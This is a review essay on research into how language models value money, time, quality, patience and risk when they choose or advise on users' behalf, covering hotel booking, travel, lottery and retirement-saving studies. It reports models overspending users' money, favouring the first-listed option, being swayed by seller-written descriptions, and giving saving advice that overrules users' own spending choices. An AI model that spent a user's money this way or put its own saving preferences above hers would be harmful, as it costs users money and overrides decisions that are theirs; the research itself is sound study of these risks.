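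In an early study, *Using GPT for Market Research* (2024), Brand, Israeli and Ngwe derived willingness to pay for products and features from GPT-3.5's answers. They found it in line with human preferences, and training the model further brought it closer. The work is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and the researchers wanted to simulate consumers for market research rather than let a model spend anyone's money.

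### Rooms in a Hong Kong hotel

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf. They told each model that it was an assistant, that the user relied on it to make all their decisions, and that it must answer A or B. The rooms come from a study of human guests, *Determining guests' willingness to pay for hotel room attributes* (2015). Masiero, Heo and Pan chose the room features for that study with the managers of a medium-sized Hong Kong hotel. Each room has six features besides its price, which takes one of five values from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. These combine into 480 possible rooms, which Reusens and colleagues paired at random to make 240 dilemmas.

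They report results for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at a temperature of 0. Only Gemini was a current model in February 2026. They left out the GPT-5 family because those models don't allow that temperature setting.

Before fitting the logit model, the researchers divided each feature by its standard deviation, so the ratio of coefficients has to be converted back into money. The five prices have a standard deviation of about HK$566, and a feature that half the rooms have, such as club access, has one of 0.5. Gemini's coefficients were 9.94 for the club and −13.25 for the price, which gives

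9.94 / 13.25 × 566 / 0.5 ≈ HK$849

The table shows each model's willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars when the prompt contained no information about the user. One US dollar is worth about HK$7.80.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
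| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone with free calls and data | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation up to 24 hours before | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Human guests valued the view most, while all three models assigned the highest value to the club and the second highest to free cancellation. Gemini's values were the closest to the human figures overall, and the difference hardly matters for the minibar and the smartphone.

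Suppose the hotel charges HK$600 extra for a harbour view and HK$800 extra for the club. All three models would usually buy the club and turn down the view, whereas a guest with the average human willingness to pay would buy only the view. If a model booked for her and made those choices, she would pay HK$363 more for the club than it is worth to her and miss a view worth HK$171 more than its price. She would be HK$534 a night (about US$68) worse off than if she had booked the room herself.

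Reusens and colleagues then swapped the two rooms in every dilemma and refitted the statistical model. GPT-4o's value for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, and Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193, so neither number is precise. But the main pattern held, with all three models' values still less than half the human figure for the view and well over the human figure for the club.

The fits also measure position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. Llama and Gemini both tended to pick the room listed first, while GPT-4o tended slightly towards the second. Converted into money like the other features, first place was worth roughly HK$960 in Llama's choices in the original order and HK$660 after the swap, compared with between HK$100 and HK$150 in Gemini's. Llama's users would therefore pay more for a room's place in the list than human guests would pay for the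 club.

### What guests of one hotel can tell us

Reusens and colleagues use the human figures as a scale for interpreting the models' values, not as correct answers. This is sensible, because people who choose a hotel on the harbour may care more about views than other travellers do, and a phone with free data was probably worth more to a visitor in 2015 than it is today. The researchers adjusted for inflation, which raises every human figure by about 18%, but a general price index can't account for changes in what people need.

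The guests also answered without having to spend any money, so they may have overstated what they would pay. Dividing by 1.21 to correct for this lowers their willingness to pay to about HK$640 for the view and HK$360 for the club. The models' values are then somewhat closer to the guests' for the view and somewhat further away for the club.

These corrections are all much smaller than the threefold gap in GPT-4o's value for the club or the thirteenfold gap in Llama's value for free cancellation. The 2015 figures are good enough to reveal errors of that size, at least for a hotel of this kind, but they can't show whether Gemini's HK$128 for a smartphone is too low. Even if a model's values matched the human figures exactly, that would show only that the model agrees with people on average.

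### Telling the model about the user

A real booking assistant would usually know something about its user, so Reusens and colleagues added two kinds of information: a record of earlier choices between rooms, and a persona, which is a short description of the user placed in the model's instructions. In the business persona, the user's company pays for the whole trip and "wants the user's stay to be as comfortable as possible". The student persona wants to travel the world as cheaply as possible.

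Values generally moved in the expected direction, but often much too far. The table shows how the value of club access changed, again in Hong Kong dollars. The last column gives the human value for the most similar group of guests.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 (all) |
| Business persona | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 (business) |
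| Student persona | −190 | 160 | always took the cheaper room | 411 (leisure) |
| Student persona and three cheap past choices | 181 | 243 | always took the cheaper room | 411 (leisure) |

Gemini's HK$92,562, nearly US$12,000 a night, means that price had almost no influence on which room it picked. The figure doesn't show that the model would actually spend that much, because no two rooms in the experiment differed in price by more than HK$1,600, and the choices can't show directly what would happen at larger gaps. Even Llama's original HK$1,874 for the club is slightly above that maximum.

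Ignoring the price is also a reasonable way to interpret the business persona, since the company pays and has asked for comfort. Human business travellers valued the club only 25% more than leisure travellers did, but they had not all been told to spend freely. The model's response was much larger than the ordinary difference between the two groups, but that doesn't show it was wrong.

The results for past choices are more worrying because those choices contain no such instruction. When the prompt included three earlier decisions in which the user had taken the more expensive room, willingness to pay for the club rose to 6.4 times its original value for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and 10 times for Gemini. Llama's willingness to pay for the view rose to almost 26 times its original value. The models treated the user as someone who barely considers price, but three such choices are weak evidence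 for that. They show that the extra features in those rooms were worth the extra cost, which could have been HK$400, and the same user might still refuse to pay HK$1,000 more the next time.

Evidence of thrift had less consistent effects. A history of three cheap choices lowered most values for every model, although the value of the view rose. A single clear example of a cheap choice lowered all of Llama's and Gemini's values but raised GPT-4o's for everything except the minibar. The researchers made up all of these histories, so the experiment can show which way the values move, but testing whether they get closer to a real person's would take experiments with real users.

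With the student persona, Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in more than 95% of the dilemmas, and Gemini did so every time. Several of the resulting values are negative, such as Llama's HK$−190 for club access, but the logit model had very few choices of the more expensive room from which to estimate them. Gemini followed its prompt, as did the agent that found the cheapest flight to Washington, which had a very long layover. To save HK$400, Gemini would choose a plain room over one with a harbour view and club access, which leisure guests valued at a combined HK$1,137, and only some students would want that.

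Combining the business persona with three expensive past choices made Gemini's price coefficient positive, meaning that a higher price made it more likely to choose a room. Reusens and colleagues suggest that the model had come to equate price with comfort. If such a model booked rooms for users, a hotel could attract bookings by charging more for the same room.

### Descriptions that raise the price

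The club also had the longest description of any feature. Its description in the prompts was that it "includes extra services such as breakfast and evening cocktails served in the panoramic restaurant", while other features got only a few words. When the researchers cut this text, Llama's value for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Averaged over both room orders, all three models' values for the club fell to about half.

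Some of that drop is reasonable, because a club that serves breakfast is worth more than a club the guest knows nothing about. In the opposite test, Reusens and colleagues added a passage about famous people's boats and the most beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view. The value Gemini placed on the view almost doubled, and the values from GPT-4o and Llama more than quadrupled, which is harder to justify. Hotels write their own descriptions, so a seller could exploit this.

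Other wording changes had less effect, at least on Gemini, whose values varied little across three paraphrases of the room descriptions. GPT-4o's values varied more, and some of Llama's became negative. Stating prices in US dollars left most values roughly the same, as did raising the temperature to 0.7.

### The models that dropped out

Reusens and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Claude Haiku, but left them out of the results. They found that room features barely explained these smaller models' choices, that the models strongly tended to pick the first room regardless of what it offered, and that the price coefficients implied a preference for higher prices. Willingness to pay calculated from such answers would be meaningless.

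The table above covers only models that passed a test of basic coherence. Excluding the others was the right decision for the analysis, but a company that wants a cheap booking assistant might well pick one of them.

A larger study of hotel bookings suggests that the problem is common among small models but also depends on the task. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) tested 28 models from eight providers, and five chose the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which Reusens and colleagues had also rejected. Llama 3.2 3B always took the first room in the Hong Kong experiment but responded to the hotels' features in Kireyev's tasks.

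### Twenty-eight models book a room in New York

Kireyev built 3,600 tasks from the profiles of 179 real New York hotels, with prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. Each task shows two or three hotels with their star rating, neighbourhood, review score, amenities and price, and the model picks one. The prompts tell the model that it is booking a room for one night and, unlike the Hong Kong prompts, don't mention a user. Kireyev ran every task again with the options swapped.

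In one task, a three-star hotel near Times Square with a review score of 8.0 costs $148, and a four-star hotel with a score of 8.2 costs $281. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three other models chose the cheaper hotel, while Phi-4 Mini, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Gemma3 4B chose the more expensive one.

The main measure is willingness to pay for one extra point on the ten-point review scale when a room costs about $250. Among the 20 models for which Kireyev could estimate it reliably, it ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, with a median of $269. These sums are large, but competing hotels often differ by only a few tenths of a point. At GPT-5.4's rate of $107 a point, a hotel rated 8.2 is worth about $21 more than one rated 8.0.

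Human figures for the same point are much lower. Kireyev converted several published results to the same scale. Studies of how reviews affect hotel prices imply $2 to $22 per point, and studies of actual bookings imply $0 to about $61. All 20 models are above that range. This evidence is less direct than the Hong Kong comparison because no person did the New York tasks. A hotel's price also depends on its competitors and costs, so the premium it can charge for better reviews may be lower than many guests would have paid. Kireyev says the human figures help judge what is plausible but do not define a correct value.

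But the models also differ widely from each other, and flaws in the human data can't explain that. Phi-4 Mini's rate is about 16 times Gemma2 9B's. On the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, so a user's hotel bill could depend more on which developer's assistant she uses than on what she tells it.

Using a stronger model doesn't solve this. Models that scored higher on a public capability index chose more consistently, and their choices depended more on price, but capability had no clear relation to how much they would pay for quality. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the full model would pay $107 for a review point, Mini $222 and Nano $500. A developer who switched from the full model to Nano to save on computing costs would also change how the agent spends its users' money.

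Eleven of the 23 models that responded to the hotels' features preferred each of the five big chains in the study to an independent hotel of the same price and quality. After Kireyev accounted for neighbourhood, seven still did. This preference could hurt users who don't care about brands, or it could reflect something about chain hotels that the listed features don't capture.

Kireyev also tested a persona, and the result conflicts with that for the student in Hong Kong. An instruction to book for a value-conscious client increased what all six tested models would pay for quality. The amount GPT-5.4 Mini would pay for a review point rose from $212 to $427, and the amount for Gemma3 27B rose from $209 to $632. The models may have interpreted "value-conscious" as wanting good value, which is a legitimate reading. But a user who used the term to mean that money was tight would have got a more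 expensive room.

Letting the models reason before answering had the opposite effect in all five models that Kireyev tested. Phi-4 Mini's price for a review point fell from $1,020 to $147, and GPT-5.4 Nano's fell from $462 to $281. In the waiting-room experiment, reasoning lowered the payment that models required for an hour. Reasoning thus increased the weight of money relative to both hotel quality and time. This brings these models closer to human figures on hotel quality but moves some of them further away on time.

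### Treats and replacements

People's willingness to pay for quality depends on the situation, and a good delegate would notice that. Someone replacing a broken kitchen knife, for example, will often spend less than someone buying one as a reward. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether 12 models respond to such differences as people do. The models chose between neighbouring versions of 100 products, each of which came in five versions that rose in price and quality. Each question followed either a plain statement of need or a cue. Some cues presented the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, and others as a practical matter.

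All 12 models chose the premium version more often when the cue suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality, as people do. On average, they chose it more than twice as often. When the user stated only a need for the product, the models' choices were much closer to those they made with the pleasure cue. A user who says only that she needs a kitchen knife is therefore likely to get one that suits a special occasion. This is consistent with the high prices for club access and review scores in the hotel studies.

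According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people's choices change because they pay more attention to quality and less to price when they see a purchase as a treat. To check this in the models, the researchers varied the price and quality of the premium version by small amounts and measured how strongly the choices responded, which they could do for ten models. Both sensitivities shifted as predicted in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, and both shifted the wrong way in 12%.

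A model can therefore get the familiar cases right and still misjudge how much more a user would pay. Sun and colleagues took their account of human behaviour from theory and earlier experiments, not from people who answered the same questions. The 26% therefore measures agreement with a theory of human choice, which is less conclusive than a comparison with actual people would be. Another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned the quality scores.

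It isn't obvious that a delegate should imitate people here. One pair of cues mentions paying with a gift card or from a checking account, and the buyer keeps any unspent balance either way. People spend more freely with the gift card, although the money is worth the same to them. The models did too, but this cue had the smallest effect of the five. That may be better for their users than a closer match to human behavior.

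### Where models and people agree

The best evidence in favour of the models comes from travel. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) repeated a survey of American drivers that Calfee and colleagues published in 2001. The survey asks people to rank 13 ways of making a journey, which differ in cost, travel time and whether there are trucks on the road. The value of an hour is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. The study, which He and colleagues cite, appeared in *Travel Behaviour and Society* in 2026.

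The 2025 version tested GPT-4o. The prompt told the model that it was the traveller and gave the traveller's age, sex, education, hourly wage and reason for travelling. Yan and colleagues tested all 768 combinations of these details and six sets of prices, and collected 60 rankings for each combination.

With the original survey's prices, GPT-4o valued an hour at $7.92 on average. The human values, adjusted for inflation, run from $6.02 to $10.56. Like people, GPT-4o also valued time more when the traveller was richer or the trip was for business rather than leisure, and these patterns held for all six sets of prices. This is a fairer comparison than Kireyev's because the model and the drivers faced the same options. It is strong evidence that GPT-4o and people agree on average about a trade-off that delegates will often face. A later version covers three models and reports that only some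 of them match the human average.

Agreement was weaker for travellers on low incomes. GPT-4o's estimate of the value of an hour of travel time was $6.74 for someone earning $15 an hour and $8.77 for someone earning $50, a rise of 30% when the wage more than tripled. Human travellers' values rise more steeply with income. In the original survey, they valued an hour at 14% to 26% of their hourly wage, which would be $2.10 to $3.90 for the person earning $15. A delegate that used GPT-4o's figure would pay tolls that this person would rather avoid.

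This limits a use researchers already have in mind. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) prompts a model to estimate directly how many francs a Swiss commuter would pay to save an hour, given the commuter's sex, age range, income range and a few travel habits. Such estimates help only if they vary between people about as much as real preferences do.

The set of prices mattered much more than income did. Yan and colleagues kept the travel times fixed, scaled the costs up and down, and published a regression for each version. The table uses their coefficients to calculate the value of an hour for one traveller, a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is on a business trip.

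| Average price of an hour saved in the options | GPT-4o's value of her hour |
|---|---|
| $6.60 (original survey) | $8.00 |
| $9.70 | $10.90 |
| $19.40 | $20.10 |
| $29.10 | $27.50 |
| $38.80 | $34.10 |
| $48.50 | $43.00 |

GPT-4o values an hour of her time at $8 when saving an hour costs about $7, and at $43 when it costs about $49. If the model had ranked the options in the same order regardless of cost, its value of time would have risen exactly in proportion to costs. It rose 3.9-fold when costs rose fivefold, so the model seems to have kept mostly the same order and often chosen the same compromise between fast and cheap.

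Yan and colleagues count this as another similarity, because people's answers in such surveys also rise when the options are more expensive. They had no human answers for the five new sets of prices, so we don't know whether people's values would rise nearly as much. Whether or not they would, the pattern is a problem in an assistant that makes choices for a user. Higher tolls don't make this traveller's time more valuable, but an assistant that behaves this way would keep paying them.

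Two other studies are consistent with the main result. *Utilizing large language models to simulate parking search* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2025) found that a model's choices between parking spaces matched research on drivers. The model preferred cheaper spaces and shorter walks, and it was willing to pay more to save time when its persona had a higher income. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a study in which GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, longevity and working conditions. GPT-5.4 valued several of these much as people did, and its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

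A model could achieve that last result by knowing only what most people prefer, without knowing how individuals differ. Suppose 70% of people choose the first of two lives. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the more popular life agrees with a random person 70% of the time but is wrong about everyone in the minority.

### Why the results point in different directions

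GPT-4o matched people on the value of an hour in the travel study but valued club access at three times the human figure in the Hong Kong study, so differences between models can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Mismatched prices can't fully explain it either, because each study took its options from the human survey it used for comparison.

The journey prompts made GPT-4o the traveller and stated its wage, while the hotel prompts made it an assistant to a user and gave no information about that user. Asking the waiting-room question in the first person roughly halved the price GPT-4o put on an hour, so the difference in role could plausibly matter here too, but nobody has run the hotel dilemmas with the model as the guest.

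Wording probably explains more. The travel options contain only two numbers and a remark about trucks, so they have little room for attractive language. In the hotel study, removing one clause about breakfast and cocktails closed about 70% of the gap between Llama's value for the club and the human value. Gemini's value averaged HK$787 over the two orders. Halving that would give about HK$390, slightly below the human HK$437.

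Free cancellation doesn't fit that account. Its description is only a few words long, yet the models valued it at 3.6 to 13 times the human figure. This may be reasonable for an assistant that has no information about the guest. She usually knows how likely she is to change her plans, but the assistant doesn't, and a refundable booking protects her if it wrongly assumes that she won't. If this explains the high values, they should fall when the prompt says that her plans are fixed, which would be easy to test.

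## Saving and gambling choices compared with human surveys

Many household decisions are harder than paying for a hotel room because the benefit comes much later or is uncertain. Someone who saves for retirement gives up money now to have more later, and someone who buys insurance pays a certain sum to avoid an uncertain loss. Such choices depend on patience, which is how little a person minds waiting for money, and risk tolerance, which is how little a person minds uncertainty about the amount.

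Economists express patience as a discount rate, the return that would exactly make up for waiting. Someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $110 in a month has a discount rate of 10% a month, which compounds over a year to 1.1^12 − 1 ≈ 2.14, or about 214%. This person's discount factor, the value today of a dollar due in a year, is 1 / 3.14, or about 32 cents.

A delegate's discount rate will affect its choices in ordinary purchases. Suppose a subscription costs either $100 for the year in advance or $10 at the start of each month. Paying in advance costs an extra $90 now and saves $10 in each of the next eleven months, which is a return of about 3.5% a month, or 51% a year. A delegate with a discount rate of 5% a year would choose the annual plan, and one with a rate of 119% would pay monthly.

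Researchers usually test risk tolerance by asking how much a person would pay for a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 60% chance of winning $100 pays $60 on average, which is its expected value. A risk-neutral person would pay up to $60 for it, and a risk-averse person would pay less.

### Early models that would not wait

The 119% in the example comes from GPT-4. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as survey participants and choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The extra delay ran from one month to three years, and the interest for waiting from 5% to 200% a year. GPT-4 took the later reward 16% of the time. To turn such choices into a rate, Goli and Singh gave each reward the value

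amount / (1 + r)^(months / 12)

and looked for the discount rate r that best explained the choices, allowing for some randomness. With rewards in dollars, GPT-4's rate was 119% a year, compared with 4% to 30% in human studies. Asking it to reason first made it more patient, but still less so than people. GPT-3.5 had no meaningful rate, because it was about as likely to wait for 5% interest as for 200%.

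Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, reported a much more favorable result for GPT-3.5. They had it divide 100 points between a payment today and one in a month, at varying exchange rates, and scored how well 25 such choices fitted a single stable set of preferences, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997, while Americans who did the same task averaged 0.985, and it was slightly more patient than they were. But when the researchers restated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, without changing the available choices, GPT-3.5's score fell to 0.884, a larger fall than in people's scores.

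GPT-3.5 could have earned a high consistency score without having a preference about waiting, because a model that split its points evenly regardless of what they bought would get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 divide points between two risky assets, between itself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. In these three tasks and the waiting task, its fitted preferences gave the two items almost equal weight (0.50 to 0.51, where 0.5 is equal), whereas people's weights ranged from 0.51 to 0.74.

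### Fourteen questions from 53 countries

By 2025, the models' answers looked patient. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025) put 14 questions from an international survey to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model 100 times and compared its median answer with the median in each of 53 countries. The table's right-hand column pools the countries with the seven models, but there are too few models to change the median much.

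| Question | Median of the models | Median of models and countries |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in one year that is as good as $100 now | $105 | $200 |
| Payment in ten years that is as good as $100 now | $259 | $1,000 |
| Most you would pay for a 60% chance of $100 | $60 | $13.70 |
| Most you would pay for a 60% chance of $10,000 | $6,000 | $100 |
| Smallest win that justifies an equal chance of losing $25 | $25 | $50 |

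The sum of $259 is exactly what $100 becomes after ten years at 10% interest, so at least some models were probably doing a textbook calculation. People's answers follow a different pattern. They want 100% for the first year but only about 26% a year over ten years, which suggests that they mind any delay at all much more than they mind a longer one. Economists call this present bias, and describe it with two numbers:

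value today of $X in t years = β × δ^t × X

Here δ is the ordinary yearly discount factor, and β is a one-time discount factor applied to anything that isn't immediate. The pooled medians of $200 and $1,000 give a δ of 0.84 and a β of 0.60. The models' medians give 0.90 and 1.05, so the models show no present bias.

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok report that four models had a δ above 1, meaning that they valued later money more than earlier money, and take this as a sign of incoherent reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which every model asked for between $100 and $110 after one year and between $150 and $310 after ten. Those ranges imply a δ between 0.88 and 0.97. The models' answers to a simpler question are better evidence of incoherence. Given a choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month, a return of about 280% a year, they split five to two. At least two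 models therefore took the smaller sum, although none had asked for more than 10% to wait a year.

The models' answers most resembled those of people in Tanzania. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok suggest that this may be because AI companies hire many East African workers to rate models' answers. But the evidence they cite is about Kenya, and they acknowledge that they can't test the idea without access to the training data. The similarity seems to come mostly from the lottery questions, so it is weak evidence about saving.

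*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that two small Qwen3 models discounted future money far less than people do on a standard questionnaire. At the human rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today, and at the larger model's rate it is worth about $95. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not follow any regular pattern as the delay and the reward for waiting changed. A single discount rate would be uninformative for such a model.

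### Asking a model to be patient

A model's default patience would matter less if users could change it. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could, using 12 models. The study adapted a common format from human experiments, in which participants go down a list of choices and say where they would switch from one option to the other. The later reward was always 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier reward, due in one week, fell from 20 cents to 13 over eight questions.

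Only two models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, began choosing the later reward much earlier in the list when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented. GPT-4o shifted in the opposite direction. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time, and Llama 3.1 8B's answers were scattered. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini also became more patient when given the role of a finance minister and less patient in a national disaster scenario.

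None of the 12 models adjusted its choices to whether the user lived in Iran, the United States or Europe. This may not matter much, because location was a poor predictor of what an hour was worth to a user. Ten of the models also failed to follow a plain instruction about time, which is more worrying. If a user told one of these ten that she was saving for a house, its choices might not change.

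The list is too coarse to show whether the models are as patient as people. A model that switches at 19 cents gets the most patient score, a discount factor of 0.95 for three weeks, but this equals a discount rate of about 140% a year. A careful saver with a rate of 5% would get the same score as GPT-4, whose rate is 119%. The sums are also tiny, and people discount small amounts more steeply than large ones. The abstract mentions a comparison with a human sample, but the paper reports no sample size or results for it.

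### Risk by arithmetic and risk by habit

The models in *Artificial Finance* priced most lottery tickets at exactly their expected value. Few households would want someone acting for them to do that with large sums. A buyer who pays $6,000 for a 60% chance of $10,000 has a 40% chance of losing the $6,000 and, on average, gains nothing.

Models behave differently when the question looks like investing rather than a lottery. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse in a portfolio task. Models may respond to a lottery with stated odds by multiplying the odds by the payoffs, and to a portfolio question by repeating the cautious advice common in writing about investment. If so, a user can't predict an assistant's investment choices from its lottery choices.

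Default risk attitudes also vary by developer. According to *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT was moderately aggressive, Gemini moderate and Llama more conservative. All three took more risk for young or wealthy users and less for people who had never invested, as a human adviser might. But *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models with people on identical tasks and found that the models fell within a narrow part of the human range. Very cautious and very bold users would therefore struggle to find a model whose default attitude matches their own.

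*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated choices with survey answers from four cities. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, GPT-4o and o1-mini matched the respondents' answers less closely in Chinese than in English, although the respondents mostly use Chinese in daily life.

### A lifetime of saving advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, studied choices closer to household budgeting than token rewards and lottery tickets. They asked roughly 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for help with spending and investing. They sent the requests to GPT-5.2 and used a smaller model to turn its replies into dollar amounts. They then simulated people who followed the advice every year from age 22, through pay rises, job losses and market swings.

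A 25-year-old with $80,000 in savings wrote that they wanted to go out more but struggled "to justify spending". The researchers assigned this request to a simulated 26-year-old with a take-home income of $62,223. GPT-5.2 suggested putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun. Overall, its advice still amounted to saving $17,845 a year, or 29% of take-home pay.

Choukhmane and colleagues summarized the advice by working out what preferences would lead a person in a standard economic model to save and invest this way. The discount factor was 1.034, so a given amount of satisfaction from spending counted for more next year than this year. Gemini 3 Flash (1.054) and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra (1.032) gave similar results. GPT-4's rate of 119% concerned dollars and a different task, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't measure the change, but the direction has clearly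 reversed.

The implied risk aversion was moderate, at 5.3. Someone with that value would accept a guaranteed $58,000 a year to spend instead of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000, while a risk-neutral person would need $75,000.

Much of the extreme patience depended on how people worded their requests. GPT-5.2's discount factor fell to 0.990, which is quite ordinary, when the researchers replaced the respondents' requests with a structured prompt of a kind few users will write. The prompt listed the person's finances and mentioned planning over a lifetime.

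Following the advice would help many of the respondents. In every age group, more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, whereas nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. But the advice also left the simulated people with money they never got to enjoy. Over 98% of their withdrawals in retirement were at or below the popular rule of thumb of 4% of savings, although the optimal amount under the economic model was almost always higher. When they lost their jobs, their spending fell by about half, in line with their income, even when they had plenty of savings.

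### Copying or correcting impatience

GPT-5.2's cut in spending after a job loss matches what real households do, but it is a bad choice for them. Many of these studies don't distinguish between matching human behavior and making good choices. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) does, by sorting answers into "rational", "human-like" (irrational in the way most people are) and "other". Most people would not pay $6,000 for the lottery ticket, and doing so would be bad for most of them.

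Good choices are harder to define when they involve patience. The case for correcting people rests on present bias. Take someone with the β of 0.60 and δ of 0.84 from the survey medians, and offer her $100 in one year or $150 in two. Today she prefers the $150, because she values it as much as about $125 paid in one year. When the year is up, she can have the $100 immediately, and the $150, still a year away, is worth only about $75 to her, so she takes the $100. A delegate that copies her at that moment overrides the plan she made a year earlier. A more patient delegate would carry out that plan, so it would arguably follow her wishes as well as serve her long-term interest.

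The case for copying is that people often have good reasons for a high discount rate. A user with $110 in her account and rent due on Friday should pay $10 for her subscription this month, even though the annual plan returns 51%. She may also have card debt, or doubt that she will still want the service in June. The delegate rates the monthly payment as a poor financial choice because it doesn't have access to her bank balance. Even without such reasons, she may prefer to spend more while she is young, and an assistant that saves 29% of her income overrules her on a decision that is hers to make.

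Choukhmane and colleagues partly defend the patient models by suggesting that their advice may be paternalistic. People tend to save less than advisers tell them to, so an adviser who wants them to save 15% might sensibly recommend 20%. Another possible explanation is that the models allow for bequests, though respondents rarely mentioned any. The paternalism defence applies only to advice, because a model that moves the money itself will hit the higher target every month and make the user save too much.

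Present bias can justify holding a user to a plan only if she made one. If she has told her assistant to put away $300 a month, it has grounds to refuse to spend that money when a sale tempts her, provided she can still change the instruction. If she has never said anything about saving, a discount factor of 1.034 reflects the model's tendencies, not her long-term interest. Ellis and Huang compared a model's lottery choices with those of particular people, but none of these studies did so for saving, so they can't show how often a model's saving choices would conflict with a user's.

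## Tests of whether a model's answers amount to preferences

The studies so far turn models' answers into prices and discount rates, which are useful only if they predict what a model will choose next. Whether they do depends on where the answers come from. The model may have a stable disposition, such as risk aversion, that shapes its choices in many settings. It may be guessing what a typical user wants. Or its answer may be an artefact of the question's format, so that a different order or layout would have changed it.

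A disposition should persist when the question is reworded and appear in any task that involves the same trade-off. A guess should be close to what most people want when the prompt says nothing about the user, and should move towards her own values when the prompt describes her. An artefact should change with details that carry no information about the options or the user. The hotel study has signs of both guessing and artefacts. Personas mostly moved the models' values in a sensible direction, but Llama's choices also implied that first place in the list was worth hundreds of Hong Kong dollars.

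The remedy depends on why an assistant overpays for comfort. If it assumes that people like comfort, describing a thrifty user should help. If it has a disposition to overpay, the remedy may be retraining or a different model. If the format produced the answer, nobody should treat the resulting price as a preference.

### How word scores become utilities

Buchanan and Foster found that twelve models were risk-averse in a portfolio task. They also tested whether the choices behind that finding were coherent. Their method relies on language models picking words in exactly the way the logit model describes.

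A language model writes one short piece of text, called a token, at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it answers only A or B, the probability of A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−((u_A − u_B) / τ))

Here u_A and u_B are the scores of the two letters and τ is the temperature. This is the logistic curve from the hotel studies, with the letters' scores in place of the rooms'. If A's score is higher by 1 and the temperature is 1, the model answers A 73% of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability that the model answers with the higher-scoring letter approaches 1.

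Economists use the same logistic curve to model a person who adds a random disturbance to each option's fixed utility and picks the option with the higher total. The match is exact if the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^−x), because the difference between two such disturbances follows the logistic curve. The temperature sets the size of the disturbances. Researchers have to infer a person's utilities from their choices, but they can read a model's scores directly if its weights are public.

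This link describes how models pick tokens and doesn't prove that they have preferences. A model that always scored "A" above "B", whatever options those labels stood for, would fit the formula perfectly. A model's scores are utilities only if they depend on the options themselves, consistently across questions.

### Six tests of coherence

In June 2026 Buchanan and Foster offered each model pairs of annual investment portfolios, described by an expected return (2% to 18%) and a standard deviation (10% to 55%), which measures how far returns tend to stray from the average. The model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. They read the scores of seven open-weight models directly and estimated those of five closed models, mostly from repeated answers. They ran six tests:

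| Test | What the researchers did | What a coherent chooser does |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Measured the probability of the listed letters | Answers only with a listed letter |
| Reflexivity | Offered the same portfolio as both A and B | Picks each letter half the time |
| Monotonicity | Offered one portfolio with a higher return and less risk than the other | Favours the better one |
| Transitivity | Offered three portfolios in pairs | Prefers the first to the third if it prefers the first to the second and the second to the third |
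| Continuity | Changed a portfolio step by step from worse than a fixed alternative to better | Reaches a point of indifference along the way |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Added a third portfolio that was worse than both others | Keeps the same odds between the original two |

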